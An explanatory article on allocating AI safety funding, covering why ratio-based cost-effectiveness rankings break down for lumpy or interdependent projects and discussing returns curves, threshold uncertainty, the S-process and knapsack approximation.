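# Choosing AI safety investments that are indivisible and depend on each other: when cost-effectiveness rankings fail

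## What a cost-effectiveness ranking assumes

A cost-effectiveness ranking lists projects in order of expected benefit per unit of cost. Health services, development charities and government agencies use these rankings to divide limited budgets, and some AI safety funders have tried them. AI safety covers research, policy work and institution-building that aim to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI systems. Funders in the field pay for student stipends, conference workshops, organisations that test new models and campaigns aimed at legislators, and a ranking puts all of these on one scale.

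That scale is the *cost-effectiveness ratio*, expected benefit divided by cost. When the benefit is a lower probability of catastrophe, the ratio is risk reduction per million dollars. The reductions are small, so a convenient unit is the *risk point*, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe.

A funder with a fixed budget and more proposals than it can pay for wants the set of projects with the greatest total benefit that the budget will cover. Under the *ranking rule*, the funder orders projects by their standalone cost-effectiveness ratio, funds them from the top, and skips any that no longer fits the budget. A project's *standalone value* is its benefit if the funder pays for no other project on the list. The rule uses the ratio rather than the size of the benefit because one big project can use up money that would have achieved more in several smaller ones.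 An analyst can assess each proposal alone and add new ones to the list without reassessing the old ones.

### Why ratio order works for divisible projects

In this invented example, a funder has $8 million and three projects it could fund. Each project can take any amount up to its full cost, and its return per dollar stays constant.

| Project | Full cost | Risk points at full cost | Risk points per $1 million |
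|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | $4 million | 12 | 3 |
| Research grants | $5 million | 10 | 2 |
| Computing credits | $6 million | 6 | 1 |

When options are funded in order of risk points removed per dollar, fellowships get their full $4 million and remove 12 points. The remaining $4 million pays for four fifths of the research grants and removes 8 more. This leaves nothing for computing credits, and the total reduction is 20 points.

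No other split does better, because moving money to a higher-ranked option that can still use it removes more risk. For example, spending $3 million on fellowships, $3 million on research grants and $2 million on computing credits removes 9 + 6 + 2 = 17 risk points. Moving $1 million from credits to fellowships loses 1 point and gains 3, which brings the total to 19. Fellowships can't use any more money, so the other $1 million in credits goes to research grants, which loses 1 point and gains 2. The result is the ranked split, which removes 20 points.

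The step works for any numbers. If a project with ratio *r* can still take more money while a project with a lower ratio *s* has funding, moving *m* million dollars from the second to the first raises the total by *m*(*r* − *s*). If each move is as large as possible, it either fully funds the first project or takes all the money from the second. So a finite number of moves turns any plan that spends the whole budget into the ranked plan, and no move lowers the total.

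Computer scientists call this the fractional knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants the most valuable load that fits in a bag of fixed capacity and can cut any item to size. *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (Dantzig, 1957) gives the solution, which is to pack items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the bag is full. The ordinary *knapsack problem*, in which the hiker must take each item whole or leave it, has no comparably simple rule that is always exact.

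### The conditions behind the rule

Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, worked out the same result for a government agency choosing among public projects. The agency picks a fraction *δ* of each project to carry out, between 0 and 1, to maximize the sum of *δ* × benefit while keeping the sum of *δ* × cost within the budget. The best choice always has a cutoff benefit-to-cost ratio, called the critical ratio *λ*. The agency carries out every project above *λ* in full and drops every project below it. A project exactly at *λ* gets whatever fraction uses up the remaining money.

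Their example has five projects, with ratios of 4.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.75, and a budget of 70. The two projects with the highest ratios cost 10 and 40. That leaves 20 for the third, which costs 30, so the agency carries out two thirds of it and the total benefit is 180. The critical ratio is 2.0, meaning that one more unit of budget would bring 2.0 more units of benefit. With a budget of 40, the critical ratio would have been 2.5. A funder therefore can't use another funder's critical ratio unless their budgets and options are alike.

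The proof requires three conditions. The projects must be independent, so that the benefit of one doesn't depend on which others are chosen. They must be completely divisible, so that the agency can buy two thirds of a project. And they must have constant returns to scale, so that two thirds of the money brings two thirds of the benefit.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser say they assume divisibility to avoid the problem of indivisible projects. The mathematical alternative is a lottery, in which the agency carries out the whole project with probability two thirds. They reject it as plainly unsuitable for public spending, and it would also meet the budget only on average. When discussing how to divide goods between two people, they note that divisibility holds approximately if there are very many goods and each is small compared with the whole. By the same reasoning, a funder who makes hundreds of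 small, unrelated grants can rank them without much worry, but this doesn't help a funder whose main candidates would each take a fifth of the budget.

Health economists later adopted the result as the "league table" rule for choosing treatments. Some have since objected that real health programmes are not perfectly divisible and do not have constant returns.

### Average value, marginal value and a fixed list

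A project with constant returns has the same cost-effectiveness ratio whether an analyst measures it over the whole project or over the last dollar. When returns vary with scale, the average and marginal ratios differ.

GiveWell (2021), an evaluator of global health charities, illustrates the difference between average and marginal value with an imagined distribution of malaria nets in Nigeria. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the full $3 million is about $6,700 per life. *Marginal value* is the extra benefit from a little more money, given everything already funded. Once the charity has its first $1 million, a little more money saves lives at $8,000 each. If a rival charity saves lives at $7,000 each, a ranking by averages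 still puts the nets first, even though money beyond the first $1 million would save more lives at the rival.

Diminishing returns alone don't make ranking by ratio fail, though. An analyst can enter the two net distributions as separate items, each with its own ratio, and the exchange argument then applies to the items. GiveWell does roughly this when it estimates cost-effectiveness for one intervention in one country or region at a time. It notes that using a single figure per organisation would lead it to recommend only one organisation. Splitting a project this way works only if the more cost-effective slice comes first. If a laboratory is useless until it is finished, the productive slice is the last one, and a funder can't buy it without paying for all the earlier ones.

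Some rough evidence on returns in AI safety comes from *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (August 2026), which gives forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals with none, part and all of the requested funding. For the campaign group ControlAI, the forecast was whether 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States would appear on its campaign statements. The probability was 39% with no grant, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. The first $250,000 therefore adds 6 percentage points per $100,000, and the remaining $750,000 adds about 2.1. The first part of the funding adds more probability per dollar than the rest in 17 of the 18 proposals, and the same amount in the other, the training programme AI Safety Camp.

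These numbers are weak evidence. They come from an AI forecaster made by FutureSearch, where the article's author works, and three funding levels are too few to reveal a jump between them. Still, they don't support assuming constant returns by default.

Keeping a ranking fixed is a separate problem. Even if an analyst estimates every marginal value correctly in January, the list can be wrong by June if the funder has made ten grants from it and nobody has recalculated. The *greedy rule* is the ranking rule with every ratio recalculated after each choice, given what the funder has already chosen.

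### A ranking of AI safety programmes

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building (drawing people into AI safety research), commissioned models in 2023 that produced a ranking of this kind. The models cover field-building programmes, including some of the nonprofit's own. They are now out of date because they use 2023 costs and research priorities, and one of the courses they assess had already closed.

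Benefits are measured in *quality-adjusted research years*, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. By assumption, a professor's year counts as ten scientists' years, a doctoral student's year counts as a tenth of one, and research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. The benefit of a programme is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it.

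*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) includes a toy case in which a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers. The programme gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of on something with no bearing on safety. With no discounting, that is 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in all, or 600 per $1 million.

The results for seven real programmes were as follows.

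| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize for finding hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
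| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social scores about 6,000 times as high as the Atlas Fellowship, but that score is nearly useless as a guide to spending money. A funder with $1 million who works down the list spends $5,200 on the social, about half of one per cent of the budget. Funding the next five programmes brings total spending to roughly $910,000 and the total benefit to about 609 QARYs, so the average falls from 29,000 QARYs per million dollars to about 670. Only the Atlas Fellowship is then left. The funder cannot simply buy more of the social, because the conference meets once a year and the value comes from the few hundred researchers who attend. The modellers expected socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

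The mismatch is even larger at present budgets. All seven programmes together cost $9.9 million. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

None of this would have surprised the modellers. They wrote that a programme with a low rating could still be worthwhile as part of a portfolio, and called most of their inputs "first-pass guesses". They also listed interactions between programmes and threshold effects among the things that their models might leave out and that might turn out to be crucial. (The Atlas figure needs an extra caution, because the fellowship had aims other than technical safety research and the models count only the research.)

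Public rankings in AI safety remain rare. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for estimates of the form "$10 million to this organisation cuts extinction risk by 0.01 to 0.1%". Read as percentage points, that is between 0.1 and 1 risk point per million dollars. The researcher Michael Dickens replied that no such public source existed and that he knew of only one earlier set of models, from 2021. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said it does use cost-effectiveness estimates to look for the best opportunities for the marginal donor. In the same month, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, ranked video channels by quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. They acknowledged that these were averages, "though we probably want to be doing this at the margin".

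### Indivisible projects and dependent projects

A video channel or a stipend scheme can grow or shrink by degrees, but some larger projects that an AI safety funder might fund can't easily do so. Examples include evaluation organisations, compute-governance infrastructure and interpretability programmes. An evaluation organisation tests AI models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour and reports the results to developers, governments or the public. Compute-governance infrastructure consists of the registers, reporting systems and technical checks that would let authorities know who holds the specialised chips for training AI and how they use them. An interpretability programme researches how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs.

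An *indivisible*, or lumpy, project yields little or nothing below some minimum size. Its *threshold* is the level of funding at which its benefit jumps. An evaluation organisation needs staff, secure computers and access to models before it can test anything. If a chip register covers only a third of the chips, anyone evading it can use the rest. A large interpretability programme plausibly needs a whole team and a lot of computing power before it can study the most capable models. The exchange argument fails at its first step for projects like these, because moving a few dollars to a project that remains below its threshold buys little or nothing.

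Dependence between projects makes a ranking unreliable for a different reason. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, writes in recommending grants in this area, "Building evaluation capacity is worthless if the institutions that use it get dismantled". Its example is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release and whose political support has weakened. Evaluation capacity and the political work that preserves such a body are *complements*, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their standalone values.

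*Substitutes* are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Founders Pledge reports that after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos, dozens of AI safety and governance organisations separately tracked the event and prepared responses, duplicating much of the work. A funder who pays two groups to write the same briefing gets little from the second briefing, however high the second group's cost-effectiveness ratio was on its own.

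When projects depend on each other, a funder can still move money between them, but the ratios change as the money moves, so *r* − *s* no longer gives the gain. Suppose an evaluation team would remove 2 risk points alone and 8 if the government office that uses its results survives. The ranking rule uses 2 for the team, but the right figure is 8 for a funder who has already paid to keep the office open.

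## Estimating how a project's results depend on its size

A funder needs more than a single cost-effectiveness ratio to estimate what a project would achieve with half the money, or twice as much. A *returns curve* shows the project's expected benefit at each level of funding, with all other grants held fixed. Expected benefit divided by the money spent is the average value per dollar, and the curve's slope is the marginal value. If returns are constant, the curve is a straight line from zero.

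### Four common shapes

Few projects have a straight line. These invented curves, in risk points, have four other shapes.

| Funding | Research grants (diminishing returns) | Testing laboratory (fixed start-up cost) | Training programme (S-shape) | Chip register (jump at a threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $2 million | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $3 million | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
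| $4 million | 7.5 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The research grants have diminishing returns because the funder pays for the best applications first and each further million goes to weaker ones. Coefficient Giving has written that it thinks of returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Going from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. This is a reasonable model of a large pool of separate grants. It can also fit a single organisation whose activities are each all-or-nothing, if the organisation does the most productive ones first and each is small compared with the grant.

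The testing laboratory spends its first $2 million on a secure computer room and a director, however many tests it later runs. Each further million buys 4 points. The marginal value is therefore zero for the first $2 million and constant afterwards. The average value keeps rising, from 1.3 points per million at $3 million to 2 at $4 million, because the start-up cost is spread over more tests.

The training programme's S-shaped curve has increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that small charities often still have increasing returns. A larger team can hire specialists for work that a lone founder does badly. Legal registration costs about the same at any size, and an office twice as big costs less than twice as much to heat. People also join a cause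 more readily once many others have.

The article's example is Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It had five staff and about 1,000 pledgers, a number that had roughly doubled in 2014, and its cost per new member was falling. The falling cost is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could result from a fixed cost alone, as in the laboratory example, or from growing fame that the latest grant did not cause.

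The chip register's results jump at a funding threshold because evaders can use the chips that a partial register leaves out. Results also jump for projects that depend on a vote or a law, because a bill either passes or fails. In the example, money past the threshold adds nothing, though a real register could probably use some of it to check its entries.

Donors often replace the curve with one number, the *funding gap*. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as the difference between the funding an organisation has and the amount it would need to have no room for more. Dalton (2017), in *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, treats gaps and returns curves as two families of models and advises donors to say which they are using. The value of extra money usually falls more gradually than a gap suggests, rather than dropping to almost nothing at some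 figure, because an organisation can keep a surplus for next year, and donors who would have paid for next year can then give elsewhere.

For lumpy projects, the greater problem is that the size of a funding gap doesn't show what a project would achieve if the gap were only partly filled. The research grants and the chip register could both have a gap of $3 million, but with $2 million the grants would achieve 6 of their 7 points and the register would achieve nothing.

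### What to ask an applicant

The most useful question for a funder to ask is probably what the applicant would do with a quarter, a half and nine tenths of the request. An applicant with diminishing returns can list what it would cut, in order. If the project has a large fixed cost, the half-size budget will show almost the same spending on rent, security and management as the full one. The funder can also ask a growing organisation what each unit of output cost at each of its past sizes, to find out whether it is on the rising part of an S-shaped curve.

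An applicant who claims that results jump at some funding threshold should be able to say what changes there, such as a vote or a rule that works only with full coverage, and what would remain if the money ran out just before it. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate the jump, because funders find it hard to trim an all-or-nothing request. Old accounts are a useful check. If a group ran for a year on half of what it now calls its minimum, the true threshold is lower.

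The answers also depend on timing. A charity that unexpectedly receives $500,000 in November, with its staff and plans already settled, will spend it on its next-best activity. If it had known in January, it could have hired people and started something larger. Returns therefore diminish faster in the short run than in the long run, so a curve for surprise donations can be wrong for a large grant that the funder announces in advance.

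### Myopic marginalism

Evaluators with good records may be tempted to skip the curve and extrapolate. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this "myopic marginalism". In its crude form, the evaluator divides a charity's past benefits by its past costs. A better version divides the most recent change in benefits by the most recent change in costs. Either way, the evaluator assumes that the next dollar will do about as well as earlier ones. Côté and Steuwer accept this for malaria nets, where one net more or less makes a small and predictable difference. They argue that it fails when benefits don't vary continuously with scale. (Continuity isn't quite enough, since a continuous curve with one steep stretch also defeats extrapolation.)

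In their introductory case, a farmer named Mnemosyne must move a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one person. Working alone, she has a marginal product of zero. When her wife Scathach, also a farmer, joins her, they lift the lump, so Scathach's marginal product is one lifted lump, although both workers were necessary. If Mnemosyne has a field full of lumps and assumes that the next worker will add as little as the first, she will never hire anyone and will never move the lumps.

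Côté and Steuwer focus mainly on harmful customs that persist because everyone else follows them. Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. In a two-person model of such a custom, each person gets a payoff of 4 if both abandon it and −1 if both keep it, and a person who abandons it alone does worse than −1. With many people, there is a tipping point *n*. Once *n* people have abandoned the custom, everyone else prefers to abandon it too. Persuading the first *n* − 1 people brings no benefit and may leave them worse off, and the entire benefit of ending the custom comes from persuading the *n*th.

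For the farmers, Côté and Steuwer recommend the *Shapley value*, a way of dividing the gains from cooperation. It gives each participant the average of what they add over all the orders in which the participants could arrive. With *n* participants, and *v*(*S*) for what a group *S* can achieve, participant *i* gets

(1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of *v*(those before *i*, with *i*) − *v*(those before *i*).

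The farmers can arrive in two orders. Each farmer adds nothing in one order and a whole lump in the other, so each has a Shapley value of half a lump.

Computing it requires knowing what every hypothetical group would achieve, which Côté and Steuwer think is usually impossible for tipping points. Mnemosyne knew from the start that a lump takes two people, but nobody knows *n* for a custom before it collapses. Past cases are few, and *n* may vary with local conditions such as religiosity.

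Even with full information, though, the Shapley value wouldn't settle how much to spend. For example, ten donors might have $10 million each, and a project might yield 20 risk points once it has $80 million. Each donor comes eighth in a tenth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2 points. If the threshold were $50 million, each would come fifth in a tenth of the orders and would still get 2 points. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show that two donors could have kept their money in the first case and five in the second. To see that, the donors need the returns curve, which gives the total for each group size. In the first case, the total is zero for seven donors and 20 points for eight.

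Côté and Steuwer treat a water treatment plant as an easy case. The plant provides nothing until the money covers its fixed costs, and after that each extra day of operation brings the same amount of sanitation. Planners have fairly good information about the fixed costs, so an evaluator can include them in the calculation and otherwise proceed as usual. Changing a custom, however, is "lumpy all the way down", because there is no initial investment after which returns become smooth.

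A funder may be able to estimate quite well the minimum budget an evaluation organisation needs to operate, because salaries and secure computers have prices and similar organisations have budgets that the funder can look up. The funder may still know little about how large the organisation must be before its test results persuade a developer to delay a release, if they ever do.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that current methods can't reliably compare lumpy programmes with smooth ones, and that donors may reasonably support either. Part of their argument is that a test which nearly always misses one kind of success can't show that programmes that aim for it are worse. This is a good reason to distrust a low score for a lumpy project, but not a reason to expect that the project would score highly.

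Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, makes a similar argument about the advice to take the easiest gains first. Suppose two donors have one unit of money each. Option A yields nothing from one unit and 2 from both. Option B yields 0.6 from one unit and 1 from both. If each donor gives to the option that gains more from the next unit, the first chooses B (a gain of 0.6 rather than 0), and so does the second (0.4 rather than 0). The total is 1, but it would have been 2 if both had given to A.

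Broi concludes that donors may need to save until they can afford option A, and may need to agree with each other to fund it. If returns always diminished, donors could spend money as it came in and would have little need to coordinate. Broi calls an intervention "systemic" if its marginal returns increase over some large range of spending, and admits that uncontroversial examples are hard to find.

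### Does uncertainty smooth the jump?

Broi also concedes the main reply to these arguments, which is that a funder seldom knows where a threshold lies. It must therefore decide based on the expected benefit, averaged over all the places where the threshold could be. This average can rise gradually with a project's size even if the actual benefit jumps at the threshold.

Suppose a project brings a benefit *b* once spending reaches an unknown threshold, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the threshold is at or below *x*. The expected benefit of spending *x* is *b* × *F*(*x*). The marginal value at *x* is *b* times the threshold's probability density at *x*, so an extra dollar is worth most where the threshold is most likely to be.

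Suppose a project reduces risk by 20 points once its funding reaches some threshold between $0 and $100 million. If every threshold in that range is equally likely, each extra million has a 1% chance of reaching it and is worth an expected 0.2 points. The average per million over the full $100 million is also 0.2 points, so the project behaves like a divisible one with constant returns. But if the funder knows the threshold is $80 million, spending only $79 million produces no benefit.

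Most real cases are between these. Suppose the funder thinks the most likely figure is $80 million, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at $0 to a peak there, then falls linearly to zero at $100 million.

| Spending | Chance of reaching the threshold | Expected risk points | Average per $1 million | Marginal value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.25% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
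| $40 million | 20% | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $80 million | 80% | 16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| $90 million | 95% | 19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| $100 million | 100% | 20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The curve has no jump, but it is far from straight. Marginal value rises until $80 million and then falls. A funder who looks only at the first $10 million sees 0.025 points per million, an eighth of the average for the fully funded project.

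Uncertainty about the threshold produces diminishing returns from the first dollar only if the threshold's probability density is highest at zero and falls from there. Broi suggests something similar: each further effort to trigger a change may be less likely to succeed than the one before. A funder who thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie in each doubling, say from $1 million to $2 million or from $32 million to $64 million, also has diminishing returns across that range. This seems a fair way to describe ignorance about what it takes to change a law, but it's a poor description of a laboratory with a known price.

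So smoothing works best where funders know least. Marginal reasoning may be fairly safe in Côté and Steuwer's hard cases, at least in expectation. The first dollars are most misleading in their easy case, but there the funder can correct the error by looking up the fixed cost.

Even with smoothing, extrapolating from past results is unreliable. Suppose that a campaign has spent $40 million without success, and that the funder had thought every threshold up to $100 million equally likely. The threshold must lie in the remaining $60 million, so the next million is worth 20/60, or about 0.33 points. Extrapolating from the campaign's record would give zero. A more sceptical funder might have started with a 50% chance that no sum up to $100 million would work. For this funder, the value of another million would still have risen, from 0.1 points at the start to 0.125. If the funder had strongly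 favoured low thresholds, the failure so far would lower the estimated value of further spending.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about shopping. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sold. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect is one chicken. Mark Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) that real supply chains have waste and slack, which absorb small changes in demand. The chance of making a difference can then be far below 1 in 25, and the expected effect far below the average effect.

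Kagan's arithmetic assumes that the shopper is equally likely to be anywhere in the butcher's cycle. This doesn't hold for a funder starting a chip register, who faces a single threshold and knows that nothing has been spent so far. A small donor to a large political campaign is closer to Kagan's shopper. Broi makes this point about Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which already had so much money that one more donor could expect to have a small effect, and several donors could expect to have a roughly proportionally larger one.

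### The best size for one project

For a project considered alone, the best size is the one at which average value per dollar peaks. The average rises while the next dollar adds more than the average so far and falls once it adds less, so marginal and average value are equal at the peak. For the threshold most likely to be near $80 million, the peak is at about $89 million, where both are 0.211 points per million dollars. The extra $9 million protects against the threshold being somewhat higher than expected.

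In the earlier invented example, the best size for the chip register is its threshold, $3 million. The best size for the training programme is also $3 million, and the laboratory should be as large as it can usefully be. The rule sets no minimum for the research grants, because their average is highest at the first dollar.

A project's ratio is highest at the peak, so a funder who can do better than that elsewhere should not start the project. If the alternatives are worse, the funder should spend past the peak and stop when the marginal value falls to what the money would achieve elsewhere. For example, if other grants return 0.1 points per million, the funder spends $95 million on the $80 million project. If other grants return 0.25, it spends nothing, even though each million between $50 million and $87.5 million would add more than 0.25 points.

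A firm pledge of $50 million from another donor would reverse that last decision, because a project that isn't worth starting can be worth finishing. A further $40 million would then raise the chance of success from 31% to 95%, which is worth 12.75 points, or 0.32 points per million dollars.

When returns diminish smoothly, a slightly lower estimate usually leads to a slightly smaller grant, but for a project like this one, it can change the right grant from $89 million to nothing. A funder without time to estimate the full curve will usually do better to estimate one point near the peak than the value of the first dollar. To do this, it can multiply the benefit in a good outcome by the chance of that outcome with a realistic budget, then divide by the budget.

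### Curves in the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks its evaluators directly for curves of each applicant's marginal value against funding. It calls the evaluators "recommenders" and the method the "S-process", short for "simulation process". In a 2021 round that allocated $9.6 million, each recommender set three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be useful at all, and how sharply the curve between those two points bent. Software then took the recommenders in turn, each time assigning $1,000 to the application with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves.

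If marginal value never rises and applications are independent, this method finds the best allocation of each recommender's share, apart from rounding, because moving money between applications can't improve the total. But the three settings could describe only falling marginal value, and the planned upgrade was to allow any decreasing function. Neither can represent a start-up cost, S-shaped returns or a jump in value.

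Suppose a project yields 10 risk points at $500,000 and nothing below that. Its first $1,000 has no marginal value, so the software would give it no money if the recommender entered an accurate curve. The recommender could instead enter a line that falls from 40 points per million to zero at $500,000, which correctly totals 10 points. But if the budget runs out when marginal value is 20 points per million, the project gets only $250,000, which achieves nothing. A nearly flat line would bring the grant closer to $500,000, but it could still fall short.

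The default settings also favored large requests, because marginal value fell in a straight line to zero at the last useful dollar. If an applicant could use $200,000, the last few thousand dollars counted for almost nothing, but with a plausible plan for $1 million, those same dollars counted for about four fifths as much as the first dollar.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders and recommended $34.33 million, well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), recommenders still specified marginal utility functions and revised them in discussion, and Tallinn specified how much to defer to each recommender. The announcement does not list which shapes the functions could take. If the software still assigns money in small steps to the highest marginal value, letting recommenders draw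 a rising curve wouldn't help much, because the first step would still appear worthless.

The 2025 round also had a "synthetic mean recommender", which averaged all the recommenders' functions and gave each equal influence. Averaging smooths jumps in the same way that uncertainty does. If four people place the same jump at four different funding amounts, their mean has four jumps, each a quarter of the size.

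The final recommendation for an applicant was the sum of the amounts from three tracks of recommenders and the synthetic mean. For Forethought Research, these were $66,000, $6,000, $17,000 and $14,000, a total of $103,000. Adding these amounts doesn't ensure that the total is enough for a lumpy project. However, Tallinn could make some final adjustments, and many applicants chose to receive money as a pledge to match other donations.

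The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks for 2026 and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It estimated $20 million to $40 million for all of them together and scheduled the main recommendations for September.

### Forecasts at three funding levels

An outside forecaster can also estimate a project's results at different sizes, without relying on the applicant's own account. FutureSearch attempted this in its August 2026 forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals. Its AI system ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and did not contact the applicants.

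The method tries to isolate the donation's effect by comparing forecasts for the same project with and without the grant. A forecast of how likely a project is to succeed "if I fund it" may overstate that effect, because donors tend to choose projects that would do well anyway.

The forecasts put the proposals on one scale by predicting whether, by the end of 2028, outsiders would take some costly, publicly documented action because of the new work. The details varied by proposal, as these examples show.

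| Proposal and outcome | Part and full funding | Probability with none, part and all | Gain per $100,000, first part | Gain per $100,000, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research: two outside groups build on or cite its research | $200,000; $820,000 | 37%, 47%, 59% | 5.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Palisade Research: two US government documents or hearings cite its findings | $250,000; $1.13 million | 40%, 48%, 59% | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
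| Transluce: two developers or safety institutes document using its tools | $500,000; $1.96 million | 21%, 25%, 31% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Timaeus: two outside groups use or extend its methods | $150,000; $589,000 | 46%, 47%, 49% | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

Across all 18 proposals, full funding raised the forecast probability by between 3 and 31 percentage points. The forecasts are whole percentages, so part of the apparent pattern of diminishing returns may be due to rounding. Timaeus gains one point from the first part of its funding and two from the rest, but the first part could actually have added more. The same is true of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose probability rises from 78% to 79% and then 81%. For most of the other proposals, the difference is too large for rounding to explain.

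A more serious limitation is that the forecasts can't show whether results jump at a threshold near the start of the curve, because most of these organisations had already paid their start-up costs. A grant of $0 from this donor seldom leaves an organisation with no money. FutureSearch notes that AI Digest has support from Coefficient Giving and that the Center on Long-Term Risk would not shut down without the grant. Timaeus has merged into a new alignment nonprofit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people.

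The value of a grant also depends on what other donors do, which an organisation's own returns curve leaves out. In *The Hidden Zero Problem* (2019), Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears express the effect of a donation as the good done per unit of activity, multiplied by the activity per dollar of budget, multiplied by the change in budget per dollar donated. If another funder would have filled the gap anyway, the last factor is zero, so the product is zero however productive the charity is.

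The outcomes are defined narrowly. FutureSearch notes that many laboratories and government institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, but only publicly documented use counts. The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, can't count because it came out before August 2026. Low probabilities may therefore reflect the habits of people who write official documents more than the usefulness of the work.

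A funder looking for thresholds could adapt the method by stating each organisation's total budget in the question and asking about a budget of zero and several levels around the suspected minimum. The funder would still need to convert the chance of a documented citation into risk reduction before comparing the curves of different proposals.

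## Projects that must be funded whole and what a ranking loses

After choosing the best size for each indivisible project, a funder has a list of whole projects, each with a cost and an expected benefit. Suppose for now that these figures are correct and that the total benefit is the sum of the projects' benefits. Then the ranking rule can fail only because the projects are indivisible.

Let the budget be *B*, and let project *i* cost *c*ᵢ and remove *b*ᵢ risk points. The variable *x*ᵢ is 1 if the funder pays for project *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The funder wants to

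maximise *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

while keeping *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ at or below *B*.

This is the *0-1 knapsack problem*. It differs from Weinstein and Zeckhauser's problem only in that *x*ᵢ can't be a fraction. The funder can first delete any project that costs more than *B*, so every remaining project is affordable alone.

### The worst case and a simple repair

Suppose a funder has $100 million and two proposals. A $10 million project would remove 2 risk points, or 0.2 per million dollars. A $100 million project would remove 15, or 0.15 per million. Under the ranking rule, the funder pays for the small project first. That leaves $90 million, $10 million too little for the large one, so the funder removes 2 points when it could have removed 15.

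The loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Chekuri and Fox (2009) give an example in the lecture notes *Approximation Algorithms*, with a knapsack of capacity *B* and two items. One item has size 1 and value 2, and the other has size *B* and value *B*. Ranking by the ratio of value to size selects the first item, after which the second no longer fits. This yields 2 out of a possible *B*, which is 2% if *B* is 100 and 0.2% if *B* is 1,000.

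A real funder would still have the other $90 million. If it can carry that money over to next year, following the ranking is a mistake only if the money would then achieve less than the 13 points the funder gave up, or about 0.144 points per million dollars. If the budget expires in December, the funder simply loses the 13 points.

Chekuri and Fox fix the rule by adding one comparison. The funder compares the ranked set with the single project that has the largest benefit, and funds whichever provides more total benefit. In the example, that is the $100 million project. The revised rule always achieves at least half of the optimum, the greatest total benefit any affordable set can achieve.

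Klein, in *Greedy and Dynamic Programming for Approximation Algorithms*, has a short proof. Number the projects in ranked order, and let *k* be the first one that doesn't fit. Now imagine a larger budget that exactly covers projects 1 to *k*. Nothing else the funder could do with that larger budget would be better, because these projects have the highest ratios and use up all the money. The optimum for the larger budget is at least as high as the optimum for the real one, so

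*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ ≥ optimum.

Either the first *k* − 1 projects together are worth at least half the optimum, or project *k* alone is. The ranked set contains the first *k* − 1 projects, and the best single project is worth at least as much as project *k*. Therefore, the better of the ranked set and the best single project is worth at least half the optimum.

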